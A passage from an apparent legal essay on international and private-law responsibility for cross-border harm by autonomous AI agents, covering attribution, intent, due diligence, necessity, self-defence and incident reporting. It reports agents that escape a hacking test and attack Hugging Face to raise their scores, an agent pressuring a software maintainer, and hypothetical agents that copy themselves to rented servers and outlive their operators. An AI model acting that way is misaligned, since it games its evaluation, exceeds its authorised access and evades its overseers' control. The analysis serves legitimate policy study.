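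| Further fact | Is the break-in attributable to the United States? |
|---|---|
| The government regulates OpenAI and buys its products. | No |
| The government commissions a hacking test on simulated networks, and the agents escape. | Probably not, because the break-in is outside the assignment |
| The government tells OpenAI to attack a network in another country, and the agents spread from there to the hospital. | Probably yes, because the spread is incidental to the attack |
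| The government learns of the break-in and tells OpenAI to keep the agents inside the hospital's network. | Yes, from that point on |

The commissioned test is the hardest of these. To decide whether an unlawful act was incidental to a private actor's mission, some lawyers ask whether it was meant to help accomplish that mission. That question is hard to answer for an AI agent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get better scores on their exercises, so in a narrow sense the attack served the task. But an exercise is meant to measure what a model can do, and cheating ruins the measurement. A tribunal should look at what the government wanted from the test, and by that standard the attack was outside the mission.

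A government that orders a real attack is responsible for more of the unintended effects. Haataja cites an example from the *Tallinn Manual* in which a state authorises a company to attack industrial systems in one country, and the company's malware also damages systems in another. The state is responsible for both the attack and the unintended damage. Haataja would apply the same reasoning to software that learns, because the state's instructions become part of the software's programming.

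This rule is hard on victims. France could have attributed damage at a French hospital to Britain if the institute's agent had caused it, but not to the United States if OpenAI's agents had caused the same damage. The rule also gives governments a reason to leave their riskiest tests to companies. Whether the United States had a duty to prevent the harm is a separate question.

### An agent with no operator

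Now suppose an agent copies itself onto rented servers in Belmark, pays for them with stolen cryptocurrency and keeps running after its original operator has shut down. It then wipes the software at Arden's port.

The location of the servers is weak evidence that a state was responsible. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), the *Tallinn Manual* treats an origin in government infrastructure as "usually insufficient evidence" for attribution. This would apply even if the agent had hijacked a computer in a Belmark ministry, and the evidence is weaker still when the intruder is known to take over other people's machines.

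Effective control includes the power to start an operation as well as to stop it. Belmark could at most have stopped this one, so its ability to unplug the servers would not be enough for Arden to show that it controlled the agent. If Belmark knew about the attack and did nothing, it may have failed in a duty to prevent harm, but its inaction would not make the attack Belmark's act. The attack could become Belmark's act if its officials began to choose targets for the agent, or adopted the operation as their own by protecting the agent from attempts to shut it down.

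Attribution depends more on who launched the agent than on where it is running. If Belmark's intelligence service launched it, the launch remains Belmark's conduct, and Arden has to show how the launch led to the damage at the port. If a criminal or a private company launched it without a state's instructions, direction or control, the damage is probably not attributable to any state.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, examines how indirectly a state can cause harm and still be responsible for it. In one example, a state secretly plants an AI tool in a nuclear facility's isolated network, and a technician accidentally lets it out onto the internet, where it damages systems in other countries. Buchan would hold the state responsible despite its efforts to contain the tool, because anyone could have foreseen that a computer virus might escape.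 The causal chain would break if an outsider had taken over a well-secured system by an unprecedented method.

Several agents acting at once cause the same problem in law as in HANSARD's replays. International courts mostly use a "but for" test, under which a state caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. Suppose agents that had escaped from two different states reached the port in the same minute, and either would have wiped everything. Each state could say that the software would have been lost anyway, so under this test neither caused the harm. Some scholars would count a state's conduct as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. By that standard, both states' conduct would count. Buchan finds little sign that international courts have adopted this approach.

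### Which obligations depend on intention

No general rule of international law makes intention necessary for a breach. The International Law Commission's position is that whether intention is required depends on the obligation. Where an obligation has no mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters".

| Obligation | Does a breach require intention? | What this means for an agent that nobody directed |
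|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty | Probably not, though some states disagree | Damage abroad may be enough |
| Non-intervention | Yes | A breach is very unlikely |
| Distinguishing civilians from fighters in war | Disputed | An honest mistake may be a defence |
| The ban on the use of force | Disputed | Foreseeable harm may be enough |

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* says that an operation can violate sovereignty even if its harmful consequences were unintended, and the Australian Army Research Centre adopts this view. Slovenia, however, counts a loss of functionality as a violation only if it was intended. States also disagree about how much harm is enough. France and Iran appear to treat any unauthorised entry into their systems as a violation, whereas New Zealand does not.

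On these standards, the American complaint about the institute's agent would be weak. The conduct is attributable to Britain, but it probably breached no obligation because the malicious code never got through. If the code had disabled thousands of computers abroad, many of the affected states could have accused Britain of violating their sovereignty, although Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a rule a state can break.

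The rule of non-intervention is much harder to breach by accident. It covers only coercion, which presupposes intent, according to the Australian study. The institute's agent pressured a volunteer or employee maintaining software, not a government. Even if the agent had disrupted an election count, Britain could have replied that no official meant to influence the election.

Pacholska uses a wartime example to show that the difficulty does not always come from AI. An automated gun guards a military base near a village under attack. Villagers flee towards the base after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and don't respond to warnings. The gun identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries, who make the same mistake, and then authorises the shooting. In the other, the gun fires by itself. In both versions, the state attacks civilians by mistake. Whether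 it violates the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters depends on whether a violation requires intent. An arbitral commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia held in 2005 that it does, but some scholars read the duty as purely objective.

### Force that nobody intended

The ban on the use of force matters most if an AI agent kills people or destroys property. Suppose Belmark's military sends an agent to copy files from Arden's port, and the agent, without being instructed to, makes the cranes drop their containers.

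According to Buchan, most commentators think a state breaks the ban only if it intends to use force, which could mean intending to hit the particular target, to use force against the particular country, or simply to use force against someone. Belmark wanted files, so it would not have broken the ban under any of these readings. Buchan rejects any intent requirement and would hold Belmark responsible if its operation caused the deaths and a reasonable state would have foreseen them.

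The two sides draw different lessons from the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map. China did not expressly invoke the ban on force, and commentators infer that the ban didn't apply because the United States had meant to attack Yugoslavia. Buchan points out that China condemned the bombing "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq called it a violation of the UN Charter. This is fairly weak evidence for Buchan's view. The pilots meant to bomb something, so those governments may have thought that a general intention to use force was enough, and Belmark had no such intention.

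The published positions on cyber operations give Buchan better support, because none of them makes intention a condition. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union also refers to expected effects. The United States listed intent in 2012 as one factor among several. However, most of the papers do not address unintended force, and that omission cannot be taken as agreement with Buchan. Buchan's reading is plausible and would protect victims better than the alternative, but states have not clearly settled the issue.

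The foreseeability requirement is meant to exclude pure accidents. Buchan's example is a surveillance drone that crashes in another country and causes serious harm. The state that sent it is responsible if a storm was forecast, but not if the forecast was good and the weather turned unforeseeably bad. Careful precautions are not a defence by themselves, because the test is what a reasonable state would have foreseen, not whether this state was negligent.

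In Buchan's last scenario, which is close to the port case, software sent to copy data from another country decides to delete data or shut down networks. Buchan thought that technology had not reached that stage. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents can choose real targets nobody gave them, although neither July incident came anywhere near a use of force. Buchan argues that states should not deploy an AI system unless they are reasonably confident about how it will behave, and that if they deploy one without that confidence, they should answer for any force the system uses.

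That answer uses a looser test than the original. Buchan begins by asking whether a reasonable state would have foreseen that the harm *would* happen in the ordinary course of events, but ends by asking whether it would have foreseen the *potential* for harm. Suppose Belmark's tests suggest that the agent does something deadly once in 10,000 runs. If Belmark runs it once, a death is possible but not expected, so it is foreseeable only under the second wording. If Belmark runs it 10,000 times, the chance of at least one deadly run is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, so Belmark should expect one under either wording. Under the looser wording, a state would answer for harm from almost any use of a capable agent, which is close to strict liability.

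The looser wording does have the advantage that states no longer benefit from ignorance. Participants in the Lieber Institute workshop observed that the results of malware that rewrites its own code may be hard to foresee. A state could try to use that as an excuse, but on Buchan's approach, knowingly using an unpredictable weapon is itself a reason to hold the state responsible. Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Beckett University, also wants objective standards, partly because nobody may be able to reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did. But when testing was inadequate, Marques limits responsibility to harm from "predictable system behaviour", which would exclude some of the cases that worry Buchan.

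The July incidents make it harder for a state to plead ignorance. The institute began its exercise four days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. If the institute's agent had caused deaths abroad, Britain could hardly have argued that nobody had foreseen the risk.

### The Tripartite Attribution Framework

Malik and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the treaty proposal, separate three questions about an autonomous operation: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. They call this the Tripartite Attribution Framework. Answering one question doesn't settle the others. The table applies all three to the two July incidents, which the paper does not discuss.

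| Level | What it requires | The UK institute's agent | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Forensic evidence that a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation | Probably met, since the agent ran on the institute's systems | Not met for any state |
| Operational | A record that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system | Probably met, if the institute kept ordinary records | Would identify only a company |
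| Command | A commander who knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and took no reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use | Uncertain | No state commander |

The separation helps with undirected harm because the answers differ. Someone at the institute deployed the agent, but nobody commanded it to approach the maintainer. A government that announced only that "a British system" was responsible would obscure that difference.

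However, the framework requires too much to serve as a test of state responsibility. If an organ of the state ran the system, Article 4 doesn't require Arden to find a written authorisation or name the unit, and a secretive government would never publish either. For example, the researchers regard the technical attribution of NotPetya to Russia as resolved because of the American charges against six GRU officers, yet they mark both higher levels as undocumented. But if those officers released NotPetya as part of their work, it was Russia's act regardless of who ordered it.

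The command level comes from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which deals with the criminal liability of individual commanders. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the article is difficult to apply to AI, since a system may act so fast that a commander gets no warning before the harm is done. That is an obstacle to prosecuting the commander, but it does not affect whether the state must answer for the harm.

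The definition of the technical level is confused too. The researchers rightly rely on Article 4 for a state's own organs, but their definition borrows "effective control" from the test for private groups. The phrase is also ambiguous for the institute's agent, because the agent ran on British government systems but used Anthropic's model.

None of the paper's three case studies tests the framework on harm that an AI chose to cause. Stuxnet and NotPetya spread without human supervision, but their makers had programmed what they would do. The paper treats Volt Typhoon as its most AI-intensive case, but the Western agencies that exposed it published commands that human hackers had typed.

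Malik and colleagues add a fourth, non-legal level, under which a government would notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. They find that at most one of the six national oversight bodies they studied, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today. The notice would create a record before anything went wrong, which would be useful evidence later. The requirement would not have covered the institute's exercise, because that was a test rather than an offensive operation.

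If states made all three legal levels a condition of responsibility, Britain could admit that it ran the agent and still avoid attribution by showing that no commander should have known what the agent would do, a defence that Article 4 does not allow.

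## Duties to prevent harm, and responses when no state is to blame

Suppose a private laboratory in Belmark loses control of an AI agent, and the agent wipes the software at Arden's port. Under Article 8, the attack won't count as Belmark's own act, because no official instructed, directed or controlled it. But Arden can still complain that Belmark should have prevented or stopped the attack. That complaint concerns Belmark's inaction, so it can succeed even though no person chose the target.

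### What due diligence requires

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop its territory or infrastructure from being used to harm other states. The leading authority is the Corfu Channel judgment on Albania's failure to warn ships about mines.

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* adapts the duty to cyber operations. Rule 6 covers operations that use a state's territory or government-controlled infrastructure, affect other states' rights, and have serious adverse consequences for those states. Rule 7 requires the state whose territory or infrastructure is used to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

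Arden would have to show that the harm was serious. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, which collects governments' positions, quotes Denmark as excluding "inconveniences or minor disruptions". The Czech Republic would count non-physical harm, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. Three idle days at a port might or might not qualify as serious harm.

Arden would also have to show that Belmark knew about the operation or, on most views, should have known. Norway would be more likely to find that a state should have known if the malware was familiar and easily detected than if it was new and sophisticated. New Zealand doubts that the duty exists, but would require actual knowledge if it does. None of these positions requires a government to monitor every network in its territory.

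Finally, Belmark must have failed to do what it reasonably could. The African Union would take account of a state's technical skills and money. If Belmark promptly orders the laboratory to disconnect the agent and the agent escapes anyway, Belmark has met its duty.

Private people generally can't violate international law, so an attack by a private laboratory's agent may not be a wrongful act by anyone. The Tallinn experts still apply the duty to prevent harm to private operations if the consequences are serious. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* goes further and says the duty "arguably" covers AI agents that malfunction as well as those that people misuse. That seems right, because Arden's complaint is about what Belmark failed to do, and a port suffers the same damage whether or not anyone intended it.

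### The governments that deny a binding duty

CCDCOE lists twelve states as endorsing a binding duty in cyberspace, including Australia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and the African Union have taken similar positions.

Britain and Israel regard due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary norm. The United States has not found enough state practice to support a general obligation. Canada expects states to act when they learn of serious harm, but is still studying whether the law requires it.

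The American and British objections matter more than their number suggests, because OpenAI is an American company and the other agents of July 2026 belonged to the British government. However, the United States believes that a state "must take reasonable steps" once somebody notifies it of harmful activity coming from its territory. An American official who received a well-documented complaint from Arden would therefore probably agree that the government should act, but would disagree with Arden about whether Arden had a legal claim if the government didn't.

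### What the climate opinion adds

In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations concerning climate change. Such opinions are not binding but carry a lot of weight. In the United Nations text, the Court draws on the Corfu Channel judgment, among others, for a wider duty to prevent significant environmental harm.

This wider duty arises when there is a risk of harm, so a state may have to act before it knows of any particular harmful operation. It must have laws, procedures and enforcement that cover private companies as well as public bodies. It must seek the scientific information needed to judge the danger, and it can't disregard "plausible indications of potential risks". The more likely and serious the harm, the more the state must do, and a rich state must do more than a poor one. A state may also have to assess risky projects in advance and consult the states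 they could affect.

If the same standard applied to AI, Belmark would need rules on how laboratories contain their agents, and inspectors to enforce them. But the Court was discussing the environment, and most governments have not extended the preventive duty to cyberspace. Costa Rica comes closest to doing so, since it applies the duty to non-physical harm caused through computers. Norway accepts due diligence for hazardous activities of any kind, but sees no general obligation to prevent cyber operations. Ireland would require preventive measures when a state knows that people in its jurisdiction "intend" harmful cyber activities, which doesn't cover a laboratory whose agent behaves unexpectedly.

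Israel warns against borrowing from environmental law, arguing that a government can supervise a polluting power plant but that cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This objection is good where the danger comes from unknown hackers, but weaker for a large AI laboratory, which, like the power plant, has a known address and staff whom an inspector can question.

Human rights law offers a narrower argument for prevention. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the European Court of Human Rights has required states to protect people from natural disasters, which nobody intends. It argues that the duty to protect life also covers threats to people in one country from AI developed in another. That duty would apply if an agent endangered a hospital's patients, but not if it delayed ships.

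### Before and after Belmark is told

The two standards differ mainly before anyone complains. In the table, the laboratory is private and Belmark's government had no part in the test.

| Situation | Duty under Rules 6 and 7 | Duty if the climate standard applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belmark knows that laboratories run hacking tests, but nothing about this one. | Probably none | Regulate containment and assess the risk |
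| The agent is attacking Arden, and Belmark's government hasn't noticed. | None, unless it should have noticed | Its rules and inspections should already be in place |
| Arden sends logs and server addresses while the attack continues. | Investigate and take feasible steps to stop the agent | The same |
| The attack is over, and the laboratory plans to resume testing. | Unclear, because no operation is under way | Make sure the fault is fixed before testing resumes |

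Austria gives an example close to the third row. One state traces a ransomware attack to a criminal group in another state and notifies that state's government, which rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate. Austria considers the refusal a breach, even if nobody can attribute the attack to the second state.

Prompt notice would have achieved little in July 2026. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, so even a government that acted within minutes of that discovery would have been too late to stop it. A duty that depends on knowledge works better against a criminal gang that attacks for months than against an agent that finishes in a weekend. The preventive standard would do more good, but it has much less support in law.

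Arden might also receive little compensation for a breach. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica massacre but awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the massacre by acting. Arden would face the same problem if the agent wiped the port's software in the first ten minutes and Belmark then ignored a warning for a week.

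A breach would still give Arden more ways to respond. Denmark and Switzerland accept that an injured state may take countermeasures over a failure of due diligence. Arden could then suspend its transport treaty to make Belmark investigate, but the suspension would have to be proportionate to Belmark's inaction.

### Paying without being at fault

Space law has a simpler rule for accidents. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if the state was careful. The convention applies to private launches too, because a "launching state" includes any state whose territory or facility is used for the launch.

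Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on finding and removing the debris, and claimed about C$6 million of it from the Soviet Union. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

To claim under the convention for the accidental crash, Canada needed to show only whose satellite it was and what damage it had done. It didn't have to prove an order, an intention or even carelessness. The settlement left open whether cleaning up thinly populated land counted as the damage to property that the convention requires.

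A similar treaty for AI would have made the United States pay if OpenAI's agents had damaged a French hospital, without any argument about Article 8. It would also have removed a government's incentive to leave its riskiest tests to companies. No such treaty exists, partly because AI differs from satellites in several ways.

Governments can track a satellite and usually know who launched it. But one company may train an AI agent's model in one country while another runs the agent on servers in a second country for a customer in a third. Drafters adapting space law's liability rules to AI agents would have to decide which of these states had "launched" the agent. Under space law, states that launch an object together are jointly liable, but a state that only hosts a data centre would resist paying for an agent it didn't know about. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download,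 tracing the operator might be impossible.

The convention's definition of damage also fits falling debris better than software, because it covers death, injury and harm to property, and it is doubtful whether wiped data would count. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) compares cross-border AI harm with nuclear and environmental compensation schemes and also finds limits to how well those schemes transfer to AI.

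Political agreement would be even harder to reach. The United States doesn't accept a binding duty to take care in cyberspace, so it is unlikely to accept a duty to pay for harm that occurs despite such care. A treaty limited to the largest laboratories, with capped payments and compulsory insurance, would be easier to draft, and states might be more willing to accept it. It would have covered OpenAI's agents, but not an unknown person running a downloaded model.

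### What the victim can do without a culprit

When no state is responsible, Arden has no right to take countermeasures, because it can direct them only at a state that has wronged it. It can still ask for help, and this is often the quickest remedy. The Dutch government would ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack whether or not any state was behind it. Arden can also contact the company that owns the servers, which may cut off a customer faster than a ministry would respond to a request.

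Arden could still use retorsion, which is lawful whether or not a state is to blame. It could block traffic from the servers or, if its trade agreements allow, bar the laboratory from its market. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* adds slowing the intruder down and watching it on a decoy system. Expelling Belmark's ambassador would also be lawful, but would achieve little if Belmark was trying to help.

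Necessity could excuse a measure by Arden even against a state that has done nothing wrong, so its conditions are strict. Arden must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and have no lawful way to avert it. As Stroppa explains, the measure must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and Arden can't rely on necessity if it contributed to the danger.

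### An agent on a third country's servers

Suppose the agent that escaped from Belmark's laboratory now runs on rented servers in a third country, Calder. In January it starts shutting down Arden's electricity substations. One region has already lost power, and engineers expect the next to lose it in six hours. An agent working at the pace of the attack on Hugging Face would take about 1,800 more actions in that time.

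Arden sends the server addresses to Calder's national computer emergency team and to the hosting company. If either disconnects the servers, no legal problem remains. If neither replies, Arden's technicians could break into the servers and stop the agent themselves. That would disable machines in Calder without its consent, which many governments would consider a violation of sovereignty, so Arden would need a legal excuse.

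| Further fact | Would necessity excuse Arden? |
|---|---|
| Arden has no other way of keeping the power on. | Probably yes |
| Arden could disconnect the substations from the internet and run them by hand. | No, because it has a lawful alternative |
| The agent has copied the electricity company's files but switched nothing off. | Probably not, because the danger isn't grave and imminent |
| The same servers dispatch Calder's ambulances. | Probably not, because Arden would endanger an essential interest of Calder |
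| Arden's own security agency had helped the agent to escape. | No, because Arden contributed to the danger |

Even in the first case, Arden may have trouble showing that its measure would work. An agent that has copied itself to Calder may also have copied itself elsewhere, and disabling one set of servers would not protect the grid if another copy took over. Arden should also save the contents of the servers before wiping anything, because they may hold the only records of who launched the agent.

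If Calder answers but refuses to act, most states that accept due diligence would say it is in breach, because it knows about a serious attack from its territory. Arden could then take countermeasures against Calder. Belmark may also owe a duty. The Dutch position covers people in a state's territory as well as networks there, so Belmark might have to make the laboratory explain how to stop its agent.

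Arden might want to let its own AI system break into the servers, because the attack moves faster than officials can respond. Stroppa argues that automated defences lack the judgement to decide when necessity or self-defence applies, and should take only measures that are clearly lawful. Their judgement may become good enough as AI improves, but France's objection would remain, because France treats necessity as a political decision for the government to make case by case.

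### Self-defence when the attacker isn't a state

If the blackout killed hundreds of people and Arden could stop the agent only by bombing the data centre in Calder, it would have to rely on self-defence. Necessity is a doubtful excuse for force, since the Tallinn experts disagreed about this and France allows only peaceful measures on grounds of necessity.

In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the ICJ described self-defence as a response to an armed attack by one state against another. Most of the Tallinn experts would also allow it against groups acting independently of any state, and would accept force on another state's territory if that state was unwilling or unable to stop the attack. In positions on cyber operations that Stroppa collected, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United States accept self-defence against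 such groups. France expressly rejects a state's failure to stop private attackers as grounds for using force against that state.

Both sides were arguing about armed groups, whose members decide to attack. It is unclear whether an AI agent without an operator can make an "armed attack". In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ considered whether the missile and the mines had been aimed specifically at the United States, which suggests that intention matters. But Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence, refers to an armed attack without mentioning who made it or why.

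Under the restrictive view, Arden might have to wait for Calder's consent or the Security Council's approval while people died. But the permissive view would let Arden bomb a blameless country over software that somebody else had lost. Even the permissive view gives Arden no right to use force if Calder is willing and able to disconnect the servers in time.

### Suing the developer

The port's owners may do better in an ordinary court. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published a statement on liability for AI harm under the private law of England and Wales. It isn't binding, though English judges have adopted some of the panel's earlier statements. The law firm Penningtons' summary, *AI liability enters the real world*, explains that an AI system has no legal personality, so only people and companies can be liable. Courts would apply the usual tests for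 negligence, including whether the company took reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm.

According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thought a developer was more likely to be liable the more its system could do without human involvement. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. OpenAI would find it hard to rely on that exception for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because it was running the agents itself, with safeguards reduced. Since July 2026, other laboratories would have much the same difficulty.

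The port would still have to prove what the laboratory did wrong, and the laboratory would hold most of the evidence. The law firm HSF Kramer expects disputes to depend on records of which safeguards were in place and why. It also explains that the main British computer misuse offences require knowledge of the unauthorised access, so a company could owe damages even if none of its staff had committed a crime.

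The EU's revised Product Liability Directive can impose strict liability for defective AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. The directive would be of little use to the port, because only individuals can claim under it. An internal research model may also never have been placed on the market, as the directive requires.

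### Telling other governments

Canada complained in its Cosmos 954 claim that the Soviet Union had given it no warning. Warning other governments about an AI accident can limit the damage and prevent a false accusation. Hugging Face's logs gave no basis for blaming a state, but a government under pressure might have blamed one anyway. If anyone in the US government had known that an American company's agents were responsible, a message saying so would have ended the speculation.

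Existing rules mostly require reports to regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. As HSF Kramer explains, the victim may have separate duties, such as reporting a personal data breach within 72 hours. None of these duties requires a laboratory's home government to warn the government whose systems are under attack.

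In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose criteria for deciding when an incident needs international attention. An assessor works through eight of them in order and chooses one of three results. "Escalate" means states must coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

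Gomez and colleagues' criteria for escalating an incident include whether AI helped to cause it, how severe the harm was and whether containing it requires help from other countries. The most useful criterion for harm that no one directed an AI to cause is a short list of events that trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of developer control. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

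The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents, some with invented variations. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The incident they classed as loss of control, "strategic misalignment by autonomous agent", produced only an alert. The exercise is a useful check for gaps but weak evidence of accuracy, since they assessed their own framework and had no independent list of correct answers.

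Their criticism of current laws is stronger because readers can check it against the texts. The EU's definition of a serious incident generally requires harm to have occurred. California's SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. But a developer may know about a theft immediately without ever learning what the thief did with the model.

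By these criteria, the attack on Hugging Face should count as a loss of developer control and lead to escalation. The UK institute's case is less clear, because its staff stopped the runs soon after they noticed suspicious traffic. An assessor could call that either a loss of control or a near miss, and a near miss would lead only to an alert. Smallpox is easier to classify, because a laboratory test can confirm it. An AI treaty would need a similarly clear trigger, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to any system outside its test.

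Governments may also hesitate to report an incident that another state could use against them in a legal claim. Gomez and colleagues mention civil aviation's practice of investigating near misses without assigning blame, which partly addresses this problem. States could agree that reporting an AI incident is not an admission of responsibility.

Britain has proposed an international agreement that could include such rules, and will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the planned Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

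There is a good case for incident reporting. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) notes that the UK institute itself sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods, so governments should expect more accidents. The G20 also includes the United States and China, where most of the leading laboratories are. But its declarations are not normally binding, and a call for incident reporting could mean anything from an annual summary to a telephone call within the hour.

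Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Britain could test a notification rule sooner by applying it to its own institute and promising to tell any government whose citizens or networks an escaped agent has targeted. That rule would have applied from 28 July, when the institute detected its agent's traffic.
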